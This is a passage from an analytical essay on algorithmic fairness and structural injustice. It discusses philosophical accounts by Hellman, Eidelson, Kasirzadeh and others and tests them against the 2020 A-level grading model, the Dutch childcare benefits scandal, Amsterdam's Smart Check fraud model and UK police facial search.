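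The right response to a failed test depends on how an authority uses the evidence. The authors advise more caution with punitive uses, such as extra patrols, but regard failure as an additional reason for supportive uses. For example, a city could use the same crime figures to decide where to install street lights. This advice is useful for a benefits office, which could respond to a suspicious file by helping the family correct its records before considering a penalty.

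The test seems weaker where evidence would lose only some of its predictive value in a just society. Past convictions, for example, might predict new ones half as well, and the four steps do not specify whether that counts as a pass. The auditor must also decide which social arrangements are unjust, which is often what people disagree about.

### Does an unjust cause taint the decision?

None of this explains why a benefits office or a bank should answer for injustices that other people committed. Hellman argues that they should because compounding an earlier injustice can be wrong. *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson, 2021) presents her view as holding that a decision compounds an injustice only if it adds to the harm the victim has already suffered and the decision-maker treats the earlier wrong or its effects as a reason for the decision.

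Suppose a state denies early release to prisoners who were abused as children because they are more likely to reoffend, and a life insurer charges a woman more because her partner has beaten her, since victims of domestic abuse die younger on average. The predictions may be accurate, but both decisions add to the harm of the abuse because of the abuse. Someone who opens a shop near a competitor weakened by a robbery also adds to the harm of the robbery, but compounds the injustice in Hellman's sense only if the robbery was a reason for opening the shop.

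*Evidence Without Injustice* objects that Hellman's principle rules out too much. If unjust policies have concentrated crime in a neighbourhood, police who respond to camera footage there also add to the burdens of people those policies harmed. The principle therefore gives no reason to prefer the cameras to the crime predictions.

Eidelson doubts that compounding injustice explains Hellman's examples. In each, somebody makes life harder for people who are already badly off through no fault of their own, which is usually bad whether or not the earlier injustice is a reason for the decision. We can test this by imagining an insurer that charges two equally badly off women the same extra premium, one because she suffered domestic abuse and the other because she was born with a heart defect. If the abuse victim has a stronger complaint, Hellman has identified something that concern for the badly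 off leaves out. I suspect many people would say her complaint is stronger, but only slightly.

Eidelson also thinks that Hellman's principle fits discrimination law less well than his own. The US Supreme Court once considered a minimum height for prison guards that excluded far more women than men. No past injustice made women shorter than men, so the rule does not compound injustice, as Hellman accepts. Eidelson can still object that it reinforces what he calls patterned inequality, in which advantages follow visible identities such as race or sex.

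In his view, patterned inequality does harm that the same amount of inequality spread randomly would not. When employers use race as a clue to skill, people who expect rejection have less reason to train, which makes the employers' belief more accurate. When a group is also socially isolated, one member's misfortune reduces the opportunities of the others. An employer who knew for certain which candidates would perform best could still make these harms worse by hiring them, so the objection does not depend on errors.

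On Hellman's view, an auditor needs to know how a particular person came to have the feature that counted against them. On Eidelson's, the auditor needs to know how the decisions will affect the groups' future positions, and the history doesn't matter in itself. He accepts that the stricter rule can be better on his view. If a bank relaxed its lending criteria and many of the new borrowers went bankrupt, the inequality between the groups might grow.

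Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, argue that ignoring unjust causes is a fault in the procedure itself. Nearly everyone agrees that a fair procedure treats like cases alike, but this requires deciding which cases are alike. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach imagine a mortgage lender whose program predicts defaults accurately. It refuses a single mother whose career has gaps because she could not find affordable childcare. It also refuses a couple from a district with poor schools and a polluting highway, where lenders long refused to do business. A fourth applicant has the same credit risk without any such disadvantage. The program treats all four alike because their risk is the same, and Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think it should not.

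They describe structural injustice as a confounder, a hidden factor that affects both the information in the application and the risk of default. The program can remain accurate for as long as the injustice lasts, so an auditor who checks only accuracy will never notice the injustice. They want designers to include information about its effects and staff to look for more information before acting on an uncertain prediction. They also think only humans are capable of the deliberation needed to judge which cases are alike. The mortgage example doesn't establish that, since a program could also take a district's lending history into account.

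It is less clear what the lender should do for A, B and C. Their risk of default is real, so with a loan on ordinary terms they might lose their homes, the danger Eidelson describes. A longer repayment period or a public guarantee might make the loan safer. But the lender cannot remove the causes of their higher risk, because it cannot provide A with childcare or move the highway away from B and C.

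## Injustice that no test of outputs can show

The mortgage lender judged every applicant's risk correctly. If its principle is that people with the same risk should get the same loan, it made no errors. An auditor following Hertweck and colleagues would stop there, because there are no deviations to test. The auditor would not examine how people came to have their claims or what power the system has over them. Two invented cases show how much these questions can matter.

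### A college that admits exactly the right people

A state college admits everyone who meets its entry standard, and its exam never makes a mistake. A thousand young people apply from each of two groups. In group A, 210 meet the standard, and in group B, 90 do. The college admits those 300 and nobody else. All the error rates and deviations are zero.

Now suppose that the two groups had the same potential at birth, but that for decades the government gave less money to the schools most of group B attended. Himmelreich and Lim's handbook chapter *AI and Structural Injustice* gives a similar example. A university that admits only people with high test scores treats equal scores equally, which may be formally fair, but it also turns away people whose schools never prepared them for the test.

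The college's auditor would notice that it admits 21 per cent of group A and 9 per cent of the other group. But the figures could be the same if the college taught sailing and people in group A tended to like boats more. She can't tell the two situations apart without finding out about the schools.

A defender of the two tests could say that the college chose the wrong principle. If claims depend on potential, each group should get 150 places, and the college deviates by 60. This reply is fair, since choosing the principle comes before any testing. But the college would then have to refuse 60 people who are ready for the course and take 60 who are not, so it would probably need to add a preparatory year. And the auditor would have no reason to change the principle until they learned about the schools from a source other than the admissions records.

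### An office that never makes a mistake

In the second case, the benefits office pays all 10,000 households exactly what the law grants them. It does so by reading their bank transactions and tracking their phones. A ministry and a contractor wrote the detailed rules without consulting any claimants. They keep the rules secret, and nobody can appeal.

Himmelreich and Lim describe an employer who secretly tracks what staff eat and how much they exercise, then serves them lunches that improve their health. The staff are better off, but the surveillance is still disturbing and perhaps wrong. They use the example to argue that counting harms and benefits misses some moral problems.

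Claimants at the perfect office lose something when they cannot appeal, even though an appeal against a correct decision would fail. They cannot know that the decisions are correct, and they may want to challenge a rule, such as one that counts a loan from a sister as income. The ministry can also change the rules next month without answering to anyone. Young's definition of structural injustice covers the threat of domination as well as actual deprivation, so it could apply here even before any claimant is underpaid. Some philosophers would call this a problem of legitimacy rather than justice, but the label makes little difference to claimants who want to know why the office is reading their bank statements.

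The two cases seem to involve different wrongs. In *Two Kinds of Structural Injustice*, Kim distinguishes structures that deprive a group of the means to develop important capacities from structures that place a group below others in power, standing or esteem. The college case mainly involves lost capacities, while the office case mainly involves power. Kim argues that a group can be deprived in this way without being placed below others. American men die by suicide about four times as often as women, partly because norms of masculinity discourage them from seeking help. Kim counts this as a structural injustice but not as oppression, since men are not subordinate to women. An assessor who considers only historically oppressed groups could therefore miss some structural injustices.

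### Mandy's loan

In *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, Kasirzadeh (2022) argues that most fairness metrics miss structural injustice because each metric concerns how one algorithm distributes one good. Her example is Mandy, a low-paid single mother of two in a city where a large technology company is expanding. The company's well-paid employees push up the price of housing. Mandy's landlord evicts her so that he can renovate and charge more, and she can't afford to rent anywhere else. She applies for a bank loan, and the company's software decides who gets one.

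After public protests, the company arranges low-interest loans and, on the advice of its in-house ethicists, makes the software satisfy an equality of opportunity metric. Mandy gets the largest loan available. The company announces that it has put social justice into practice, but housing is still unaffordable, and Mandy will probably end up deep in debt.

On Kasirzadeh's account, the metric does not help because the problem comes from the company's power over the city, which does not appear in a table of loan decisions. The metric can even do harm if it lets the company take credit for relieving a problem it continues to cause.

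A better test of outputs would catch part of this. An auditor who followed the borrowers for five years and recorded their debts would see that the loans had left people like Mandy worse off, but not why housing had become so expensive. Kasirzadeh also calls the fairness of the loans "largely beside the point", which seems too strong. If the software had rejected applicants because of their race, Mandy's neighbours would have faced another injustice. Elsewhere in the paper she treats distributive and structural justice as complements, which is easier to defend.

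Hertweck and colleagues "strongly agree" with her and urge practitioners not to treat a passed statistical test as proof of justice. But they still use "structural injustice" in their narrow, data-based sense. The division of labour is sensible, but the term is unfortunate because the perfect office could truthfully announce that an audit had found no structural injustice, and most people would take this to mean much more than it does.

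### Ideals and second-best worlds

The philosopher Sina Fazelpour and the computer scientist Zachary Lipton attribute the problem to the method behind the metrics. Rawls separated ideal theory, which works out principles for a society where conditions are favourable and everyone complies, from non-ideal theory, which deals with injustice and people who do not comply. According to Sahlgren's *When the Ideal Does Not Compute* (2024), Fazelpour and Lipton see research on fair algorithms as ideal theory on a small scale. Researchers describe a perfectly fair model, measure how far a real one falls short, and try to close the gap. The two-test approach allows for mistakes but also measures them against an ideal.

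Fazelpour and Lipton object that closing one gap may widen another, and the ideal doesn't determine which gap matters more. The size of a gap also doesn't reveal its cause. An ideal that assumes everyone does their part gives a decision-maker no guidance when others haven't done theirs.

The college is in that position, because the schools failed group B before the college saw them. Sahlgren mentions three views of what one party owes when another fails to do its share. On the first, the college has to do only its own share, which is to run an honest exam. On the second, it must also take over the schools' share, perhaps by paying for the preparatory year. On the third, the schools' failure releases the college from its own duty. The third view seems implausible here, since a dishonest exam would only make things worse for group B. But the college's perfect record doesn't help to choose between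 the first two.

Sahlgren finds no sharp line between ideal and non-ideal approaches and describes six that idealize less than the usual one. A designer can start from obvious wrongs instead of a definition of fairness, rank the feasible options, or treat fairness as a target to reach over several years. She can also take account of past injustice, of what people do with a system's output, and of others who will not comply. Sahlgren thinks these approaches complement the ideal ones, because people who make a series of compromises can lose sight of their purpose. That is hard to dispute, but an assessor with a limited budget still has to decide which of the six to use.

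### Tools that nobody built

Medicine provides real examples of injustice that arises before a system has any outputs. In *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* (*Feminist Philosophy Quarterly*, 2022), Lin and Chen say that AI bias exists when AI systems and other social factors together make existing inequalities worse. They look for it at each stage of a medical AI system's life, from choosing the problem it will address to using it in hospitals.

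Funding partly determines which problems developers work on. In the United States, cystic fibrosis mostly affects white people and sickle cell disease mostly affects black people. The two are about equally severe, but cystic fibrosis receives 3.4 times as much funding per patient. If developers therefore build a diagnostic tool only for cystic fibrosis, an auditor can compare its error rates across groups, but she won't learn from them that sickle cell patients have no such tool.

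Later stages raise other problems. A rich hospital may use a program as a second opinion, while a poor one relies on it because there are too few doctors. The program could make the same number of errors in both places, but the poor hospital may have nobody to catch them.

An audit's result also depends on whose account the auditor takes as true. Poorer patients and patients of colour report more pain from knee arthritis than doctors' readings of their X-rays predict. Pierson and colleagues, whose study Lin and Chen describe, trained a program to predict patients' reports of pain instead of doctors' grades. Its predictions accounted for much more of the difference in pain than the grades did, which suggests that the X-rays contained signs of damage that the standard guidelines overlooked. Those guidelines were decades old and came mostly from studies of white British patients. An auditor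 who took the doctors' grades as the truth might have counted the program's improvements as errors.

We normally blame people only if they had some control over what happened and knew what they were doing. Thousands of people contribute to a medical AI system, and few meet both conditions. Lin and Chen therefore adopt Young's view that everyone whose actions help sustain an unjust structure shares responsibility for changing it, whether or not they are to blame. People can fulfil this responsibility only by acting together, and how much each should do depends on their power, their privilege, their interest in change and their ability to organise. For example, a research funder could pay for work on sickle cell disease, and a patients' association could press it to do so.

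A responsibility shared by nearly everyone may be easy for each person to ignore. Lin and Chen admit that their claim may seem vague and respond with recommendations for each stage, such as involving marginalised groups when developers choose a problem.

### Measuring the surroundings

Tang, London and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, propose using social determinants to measure some of what the usual audits leave out. They define a social determinant as a feature of a place, institution or policy rather than of a person. Social forces such as public investment must largely explain why it varies. If it is an average over people, the boundaries must not have been drawn according to the characteristic being averaged. School funding in a postal district qualifies, but the postcode is only a label and,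 as Tang and colleagues point out, can't be improved the way the district's schools can.

The college shows what this could add to a comparison of groups. Suppose the auditor finds out which schools the applicants attended:

| Admitted | Well-funded schools | Poorly funded schools | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 200 of 800 (25%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 210 of 1,000 (21%) |
| Group B | 50 of 200 (25%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 90 of 1,000 (9%) |

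If she had compared only the groups, she would have counted the 200 people in group A from poorly funded schools among the fortunate, although their chances were as bad as anyone's. The new table also suggests what to change. But someone else could use it to argue that the college has no problem, because the gap between the groups disappears once we account for schooling. Tang and colleagues reject using such figures to explain the gap away, because their aim is to find the unjust condition.

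In their real data, income varies widely within one group. Among African American women in California, the median income was $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. This doesn't prove that the area causes the difference, since people with more money can afford to live in better areas. The evidence on breast cancer screening is stronger. In one American health system with a single screening guideline, white women in poor areas had their first screening on average over three years later than white women in rich areas. In a simulation, giving the poor region the rich region's screening ages raised early detections from 1,367 to 1,461 per 10,000 screenings.

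Tang and colleagues also argue that remedies based on group membership alone can create new injustice. They model a selective college, a rich region and a poor one, and assume that applicants' preparation depends only on their region. Suppose a minority makes up a fifth of applicants and the college reserves 40 per cent of its places for them, so that their admission rate is 2.67 times the majority's. Their theorem implies that majority applicants from the poor region will have to meet a higher standard than minority applicants from the rich region, unless people in the rich region are at least 2.67 times as likely as people in the poor region to reach some given score.

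The harm therefore becomes harder to avoid as the regions become more equal, which Tang and colleagues call a paradox. This is less strange than it sounds, because coming from the poor region is then less of a disadvantage, and what remains is the familiar complaint that quotas hold different groups to different standards. The model also leaves out discrimination within a region or a school, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, and that is one of the main reasons for having quotas.

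Their proposed metric, "Social Determinant Parity", compares outcomes between more and less deprived areas, much as older metrics compare outcomes between races. It needs information from outside the decision system, but it still compares outcomes, so it would not reveal the injustice in the perfect office. One could record which regions allow appeals, but outcomes will not differ between them if every region pays everyone correctly.

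### Must there be a wrongdoer?

Himmelreich and Lim report the complaint that talk of structural injustice is loose conjecture about causes, perhaps with a political motive. They answer by pointing to the lower medical spending on black patients that led to the hospital program's errors. Researchers can check claims about what causes this lower spending. For example, many people attribute black Americans' distrust of medicine to the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated, but too few black Americans know about the study for it to be the direct explanation. Some of the other explanations are still hypotheses.

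*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* makes a moral objection. When a regulator or campaigner calls an algorithm biased, they are demanding that somebody change it. The paper argues that people may make such demands of others only if nobody could reasonably disagree. It adds that most definitions of bias assume that justice requires equality and that any contribution to an unjust structure is wrong, but reasonable people reject both assumptions.

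One of the paper's examples is a program that screens people with diabetes for a serious eye disease. Trained staff detect 90 per cent of cases. The program detects 97 per cent in an ethnic minority and 100 per cent in everyone else. An egalitarian will find at least something wrong with this new gap, but someone who only wants everyone to get good enough care may not. If the program detected only 89 per cent of the minority's cases, it would be unjust under every theory of justice the paper considers, because those patients would get worse care than before.

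The paper then adds that the minority makes up at least a fifth of people with diabetes but only 7.3 per cent of those whom staff refer to a specialist, largely because its members can't afford to take time off work for screening. The program would refer more of them, but their share would fall to 7.1 per cent because referrals of other patients would rise by a larger proportion. This looks like AI bias on Lin and Chen's definition. The paper replies that a diagnostic tool is not responsible for solving workplace discrimination, so one can reasonably deny that using it is wrong. That seems right about this tool, since withholding it would leave some members of the minority undiagnosed and would not help anyone attend screening.

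Applied as a general rule, though, the requirement gives a veto to the most permissive reasonable view, so its effect depends heavily on which views count as reasonable. The paper excludes libertarians who see nothing wrong with racial discrimination. Others might also exclude anyone who sees nothing wrong with group B's schools. Either way, an auditor can report the two detection rates and the reason for poor attendance without using the word "bias".

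The philosopher David Estlund raises a different difficulty, which Kim summarises as the question of how an outcome can give people a moral grievance if nobody is to blame for it. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* attributes to Estlund the view that every structural injustice is caused partly by wrongdoing, but that many people who contribute to it do nothing wrong. For example, legislators who imposed segregation acted wrongly, but a family that later sold its house at the market price probably didn't.

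On this view, whether group B has a grievance depends on why its schools were poor. If the cause was officials' prejudice, those officials did wrong. But the cause may have been the collapse of a local industry, which reduced tax revenue. In that case, officials who know about the schools and can afford to improve them still do wrong if they don't. Once an audit has publicised the problem, they can't plead ignorance. This reply doesn't cover cases that nobody could foresee or remedy, so Estlund's question still needs an answer there.

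A follower of Nozick would look only at how people acquired what they have. If group A's parents paid for better schools with money they had earned honestly, group B could not claim an injustice, even if none of its members got into the college. If the money came from slavery or theft, group B might be owed compensation. Publicly funded schools are harder for a libertarian to defend, because someone who regards taxes as unjust takings should also object when the state shares out the proceeds unequally.

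Nozick and Young would agree that the college's admission figures can't settle the matter, but they would have the auditor look for different things. Nozick would want to know whether past transfers were just, while Himmelreich and Lim, following Young, focus on the causes that maintain a disadvantage rather than those that started it. We need the history to decide who deserves compensation, but to improve the schools it is more useful to know which funding rule keeps them poor today.

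### Questions that need no output data

An assessor can ask how a system exercises power without first resolving these disputes. Laws, contracts, meeting minutes and appeal procedures contain many of the answers, so she can start before the system has decided any cases.

She can ask who is subjected to the system and whether they can avoid it. A government might use software to look for fraud among benefit claimants but not among people with large investments. Comparing claimants with one another will not reveal that choice, however evenly the errors fall among them. Claimants who need the money to live also can't go elsewhere, as a shop's customers can.

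An assessor should also ask who set the system's aim. The hospital program predicted costs instead of illness because somebody had asked for that. Lin and Chen ask who has a say in such decisions, and they suggest panels of ordinary citizens, chosen to resemble the population and given enough time and information to deliberate. The assessor should check what changed after the panel met, and whether it met before the ministry signed the contract, since citizens consulted after that have no real say.

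Finally, she can ask who bears the burden of correcting a mistake. Suppose two offices each wrongly suspect 100 households that are due €400 a month. The first keeps paying while it investigates. The second stops the money at once and leaves each household to collect documents and wait three months, then pays the arrears in full. At the end of the year, both offices' totals show that every household received what it was due. But each household at the second office was €1,200 short by the time the arrears arrived, and some may have lost their homes. The first office's rule also costs money, because ineligible households are paid for longer, but the public bears that cost and can usually afford it better.

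## Four deployed systems put through the tests

Unlike invented offices, real systems seldom come with complete records of what everyone was due, what they got and why each mistake happened. English exam boards graded pupils in 2020 without any exams to check the grades against. The Dutch tax service ruined thousands of families over childcare benefits, and it is still hard to tell how many of them its risk model picked out. Amsterdam tested a welfare fraud model with unusual care but still abandoned it. British police search custody photographs with software whose error rates depend on a setting that the government won't disclose.

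### England's A-level grades in 2020

A-levels are exams that pupils in England usually take at 18, and universities choose students largely by their grades. In March 2020 the government cancelled the exams because of the pandemic and said that the replacement grades should follow a similar pattern to other years. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) sets out how the exams regulator went about this. For each pupil and subject, teachers sent in the grade the pupil would most likely have achieved and a place in a rank order of the class. The exam boards then worked out most grades in three steps:

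1. Find the grades that the school's pupils got in the subject over the previous three years. In Ofqual's example, 6 of 89 past pupils got an A*, or 6.7 per cent.
2. Adjust those shares if this year's pupils had better or worse earlier exam results than past pupils.
3. Hand out the grades in the teachers' rank order. At 6.7 per cent, the top two pupils in a class of 30 get an A*.

Except in small classes, the teachers' own grades had no influence. The boards lowered 39.1 per cent of them, about 281,000 grades, nearly always by one grade, and raised 2.2 per cent. The national results ended up close to those of 2019:

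| Share of grades | 2019 exams | Teachers' grades, 2020 | Model's grades, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 7.7% | 13.9% | 8.9% |
| A or above | 25.2% | 37.7% | 27.6% |
| B or above | 51.1% | 64.9% | 53.8% |
| C or above | 75.5% | 87.0% | 78.0% |

If the principle is that the national distribution should stay roughly the same, the model passes the pattern test easily. A lowered grade was not necessarily a mistake. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day, and some pupils have a bad day in any exam year.

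But the table would look the same if any two pupils had swapped grades. Each pupil's claim was to the grade she would most likely have got herself, and checking that requires a year with real exams. Ofqual therefore ran the model on 2019 and compared its predictions with the actual results:

| Subject | Exactly right | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|
| History | 67.9% | 98.6% |
| Mathematics | 60.6% | 96.1% |
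| French | 49.7% | 91.7% |
| German | 42.1% | 87.0% |
| Italian | 26.7% | 75.0% |

Of the 83,898 candidates in mathematics, about 33,000 would have received the wrong grade, including about 3,300 whose grade would have been off by two or more. These figures assume that every teacher ranked the class correctly.

Ofqual replied that ordinary marking is about as unreliable, since two examiners often disagree about a grade. That comparison makes the model look slightly better than it is, because it leaves out ranking mistakes. Also, an examiner's slip can affect any pupil, whereas the model makes its errors where a class differs from the school's earlier ones in ways that past exam results don't predict. Suppose two pupils would both have got an A*, one at the school in Ofqual's example and the other at a school where nobody had got one in three years. The second pupil could not get an A*, however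 highly her teachers ranked her, unless her class had stronger earlier results than its predecessors.

In its equality analysis, done before the results came out, Ofqual checked whether the model over- or under-predicted a school's 2019 grades depending on who attended the school, but did not look for pupils like her. The effects it found were tiny. In GCSE English, for example, each extra percentage point of girls was associated with an underestimate of 0.08 points in the share reaching grade 4. But opposite errors can cancel out in such averages, for instance if the model underrates an unusually good class in one poor district and overrates an unusually bad one in another.

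Ofqual compared the gaps between groups in the 2020 grades with those of earlier years. Between 2019 and 2020, the share of entries graded A or above fell from 18.1 to 18.0 per cent for pupils eligible for free school meals and rose from 24.2 to 25.1 per cent for other pupils. The gap grew by one percentage point, though it was only slightly larger than in 2018. The share for pupils with special educational needs but no formal statement of them fell from 23.4 to 22.0 per cent. Once Ofqual allowed for other characteristics, the biggest change was that boys lost a small advantage over comparable girls. Ofqual concluded that there was no evidence of bias.

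That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a model that repeats each school's past results will tend to repeat the past gaps between groups, and so was likely to pass. The analysis also didn't compare errors, because without exams nobody knew which of the 2020 grades were wrong.

Critics suspected that the boards had marked poorer pupils down more heavily. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) gives this some support, but only for the lower grades. Replacing the teachers' grades cut the share of pupils with a C or above by 10.4 points in the most disadvantaged third and 8.3 points in the least disadvantaged third. The share with an A* fell less in the most disadvantaged third, by 4.2 points against 5.9, though each group lost about two fifths of the A* grades its teachers had given. Ofqual warns that teachers tend to overestimate disadvantaged pupils more, so a larger cut could mean that there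 was more overestimation to correct.

#### Small classes

The rule for small classes has a clearer effect. A few past pupils are a poor guide to the present, so Ofqual measured the size of a class by combining current and past numbers:

H = 1 / (0.5/n₁ + 0.5/n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of pupils this year and n₂ the number in the past data. If H was below 5, pupils got their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, only the statistics counted. Between 5 and 15, the boards blended the teachers' grades with the statistics. A class of 8 with 24 past pupils has an H of 12, so the teachers' grades had a weight of (15 − 12)/10, or 30 per cent.

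Since teachers were generous, pupils in small classes gained. Among pupils whose earlier results Ofqual could match, the share with an A or above was 19.7 points higher than predicted in Latin and 17.5 in music, but only 0.4 in mathematics. The type of school mattered too:

| Grades at A or above | 2019 | 2020 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent schools | 43.9% | 48.6% | 4.7 |
| Comprehensives | 19.8% | 21.8% | 2.0 |
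| Academies | 23.6% | 25.3% | 1.7 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | 0.3 |

Small classes probably explain much of the rise at independent schools, though Ofqual did not isolate their effect. Relative to their earlier results, independent schools and comprehensives both gained about a tenth. The colleges, which often teach large classes, gained hardly anything and seem to have the strongest complaint.

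Ofqual could have kept the national total down by lowering everybody else's grades to make up for the small classes. It refused because this would have left pupils in large classes worse off in absolute terms. That is a sensible objection to levelling down, but a grade's value depends partly on the grades other people get. If a university has forty places, one applicant's undeserved A can keep another applicant out, so an inflated grade can harm other people in a way that a benefits overpayment might not.

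The government dropped the model within days of the results. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that each pupil received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* later found that average grades had risen most at schools with lower past results. The model might have held those schools back, or they might just have had more room to rise. According to a summary reposted as FE News' *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level* (2020), the calculated grades would have preserved the old relationships between pupils' backgrounds and their results better than the final grades did. That counts in the model's favour only if the old relationships were fair.

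### The Dutch childcare benefits system

The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare costs. The benefits branch of the tax service paid it in advance, based on parents' estimates, and checked the claims later. From 2013 it used a self-learning risk model, trained on past claims that officials had classed as correct or incorrect, to choose some of the claims to check. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring claims by hand, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that they received no explanation of why a claim had scored highly.

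The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in 2020 that the tax service's model had used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an input until October 2018. Nationality was somewhat relevant, since foreign parents could claim only if they lived in the country lawfully, but officials could have checked their residence status instead. The authority found the practice discriminatory. In 2021 it fined the tax service €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data, including keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities long after the service should have deleted them.

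The model was only one cause of the harm. A fraud team investigated whole childminding agencies and treated every family that used them as suspect. In a 2017 report, the National Ombudsman described how officials had stopped the benefits of 232 families connected with a single agency. The families had to prove they were entitled to the money, often without being able to find out which documents were missing.

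The repayment demands that followed did the most damage. Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year and the state pays €10,000 of it, but the family can prove payments of only €11,500. If repayment were proportional to the shortfall, the family would owe about €400. The tax service read the law as all or nothing and could reclaim the whole €10,000. Parents ended up owing tens of thousands of euros, and officials refused ordinary repayment plans to those they classed as having acted with intent or gross negligence. Some parents lost their homes or jobs.

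A pattern test would have given opposite results depending on how the auditor read the law. The family was due nothing and got nothing on the tax service's reading, so the test would have found no deviation, but on the proportional reading the family was about €9,600 short. The country's highest administrative court, part of the Council of State, accepted the tax service's harsh reading for years, until October 2019. Before then, an auditor who took the official interpretation as the principle would have classed many of the worst injustices as correct decisions.

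The distribution of errors across groups is less well documented. In 2022, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found in a preliminary investigation that the tax service had checked applicants of foreign origin more often than others. This finding concerns checks rather than mistakes, but every check exposed a family to the all-or-nothing rule.

A parliamentary committee called the treatment of parents an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. A larger parliamentary inquiry reported in 2024 that government, parliament and the courts had all failed, and it warned that something similar could happen again. The authorities have since recognised around 40,000 parents as victims. It remains unclear how many of them officials found through the model rather than through the agency investigations, and how much the nationality input affected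 their scores.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam wanted a fraud model without those faults. Its Smart Check scored new welfare applications to decide which ones an investigator should look at. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how journalists checked it. The city could not lawfully hand over individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals.

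The model used 15 facts about each applicant, none of which was nationality, gender or ethnicity, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. A flag did not stop any money. But an investigator could then ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home, so being flagged wrongly was still a harm. The journalists give these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
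|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The second and third rows together give the base rates. If 13.7 per cent of all Dutch applicants make up 25.9 per cent of the Dutch applicants who needed no investigation, then 53 per cent of Dutch applicants needed none. For non-Dutch applicants the figure is 40 per cent. It follows that the model was right about 60 per cent of Dutch applicants and 58 per cent of non-Dutch ones. It would have been right about slightly more non-Dutch applicants if it had flagged them all. The model therefore did badly on the simplest pattern test, even without a comparison between the groups.

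The result of the deviation test depends on which row is used. Non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were far more likely to be flagged than their Dutch counterparts, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be mistaken. The city chose the second row, the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That aim is reasonable, but equalising this share would still have exposed people with the same claim to be left alone to different risks. If the model had wrongly flagged exactly 15 per cent of each group, it would have flagged 28 per cent of the Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong and 37 per cent of the non-Dutch.

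The bias may have come from the past investigations on which the city trained the model. Caseworkers may have been quicker to judge a foreigner's application suspicious, and the city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of welfare recipients.

The model had wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. To correct this bias, the city changed the weight of each case in training. Suspicious cases counted for more if the person had a Western nationality and for less otherwise, while innocent cases were weighted the opposite way. The retrained model wrongly flagged the two groups at almost the same rate. However, the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened, and the city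 had not tried to correct biases unrelated to nationality.

When base rates differ, an imperfect model can't equalise every measure at once, but some gaps can shrink together. Flagging fewer innocent non-Dutch applicants, for instance, would have narrowed the gaps in the first three rows of the table. *Lighthouse Reports* therefore goes a bit too far when it describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed.

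From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, and its flags now had consequences. Several biases reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and it wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and investigators were hardly any more likely to find a real problem. In late November the city announced it would shelve the project.

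No one yet knows why the biases reversed. The cut-off was probably too low for a population with so few suspicious cases, which explains why the model flagged too many people but not why it flagged different people. The published method gives no margins of error and the pilot lasted only three months, so chance may have contributed. Lighthouse Reports also notes that the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

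It is also uncertain whether applicants were better off once the city stopped. In the earlier comparison, caseworkers had wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants apparently less often than Dutch ones. During the pilot, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' first screening, so there was nothing to compare it with. Still, the city had set goals for the model in advance and stopped the pilot when the model did not meet them. Rotterdam, by contrast, told the same journalists that it had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

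### Police face searches in the United Kingdom

The Police National Database holds about 19 million police photographs of people in custody. When officers have a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a doorbell camera, software from Cognitec searches the database for similar faces. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must review any match, and they may treat it only as a lead, not as evidence.

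The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), published that December, tested the software with photographs of 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody images. A search counts as a false positive if the person is not in the database but the software returns somebody anyway. How often that happens depends on the threshold, the similarity score a face must reach before it appears as a match:

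| Threshold | Correct match found | False positives, white | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

A setting of 0.80 looks excellent on a test of overall accuracy, because the software finds 99 per cent of the people it should find and returns a wrong face in only 2.7 per cent of the other searches. The deviation test shows that hardly any of the wrong faces come from searches for white people. Comparing races alone would still have hidden that, among Black volunteers, almost all the wrong faces come from searches for women.

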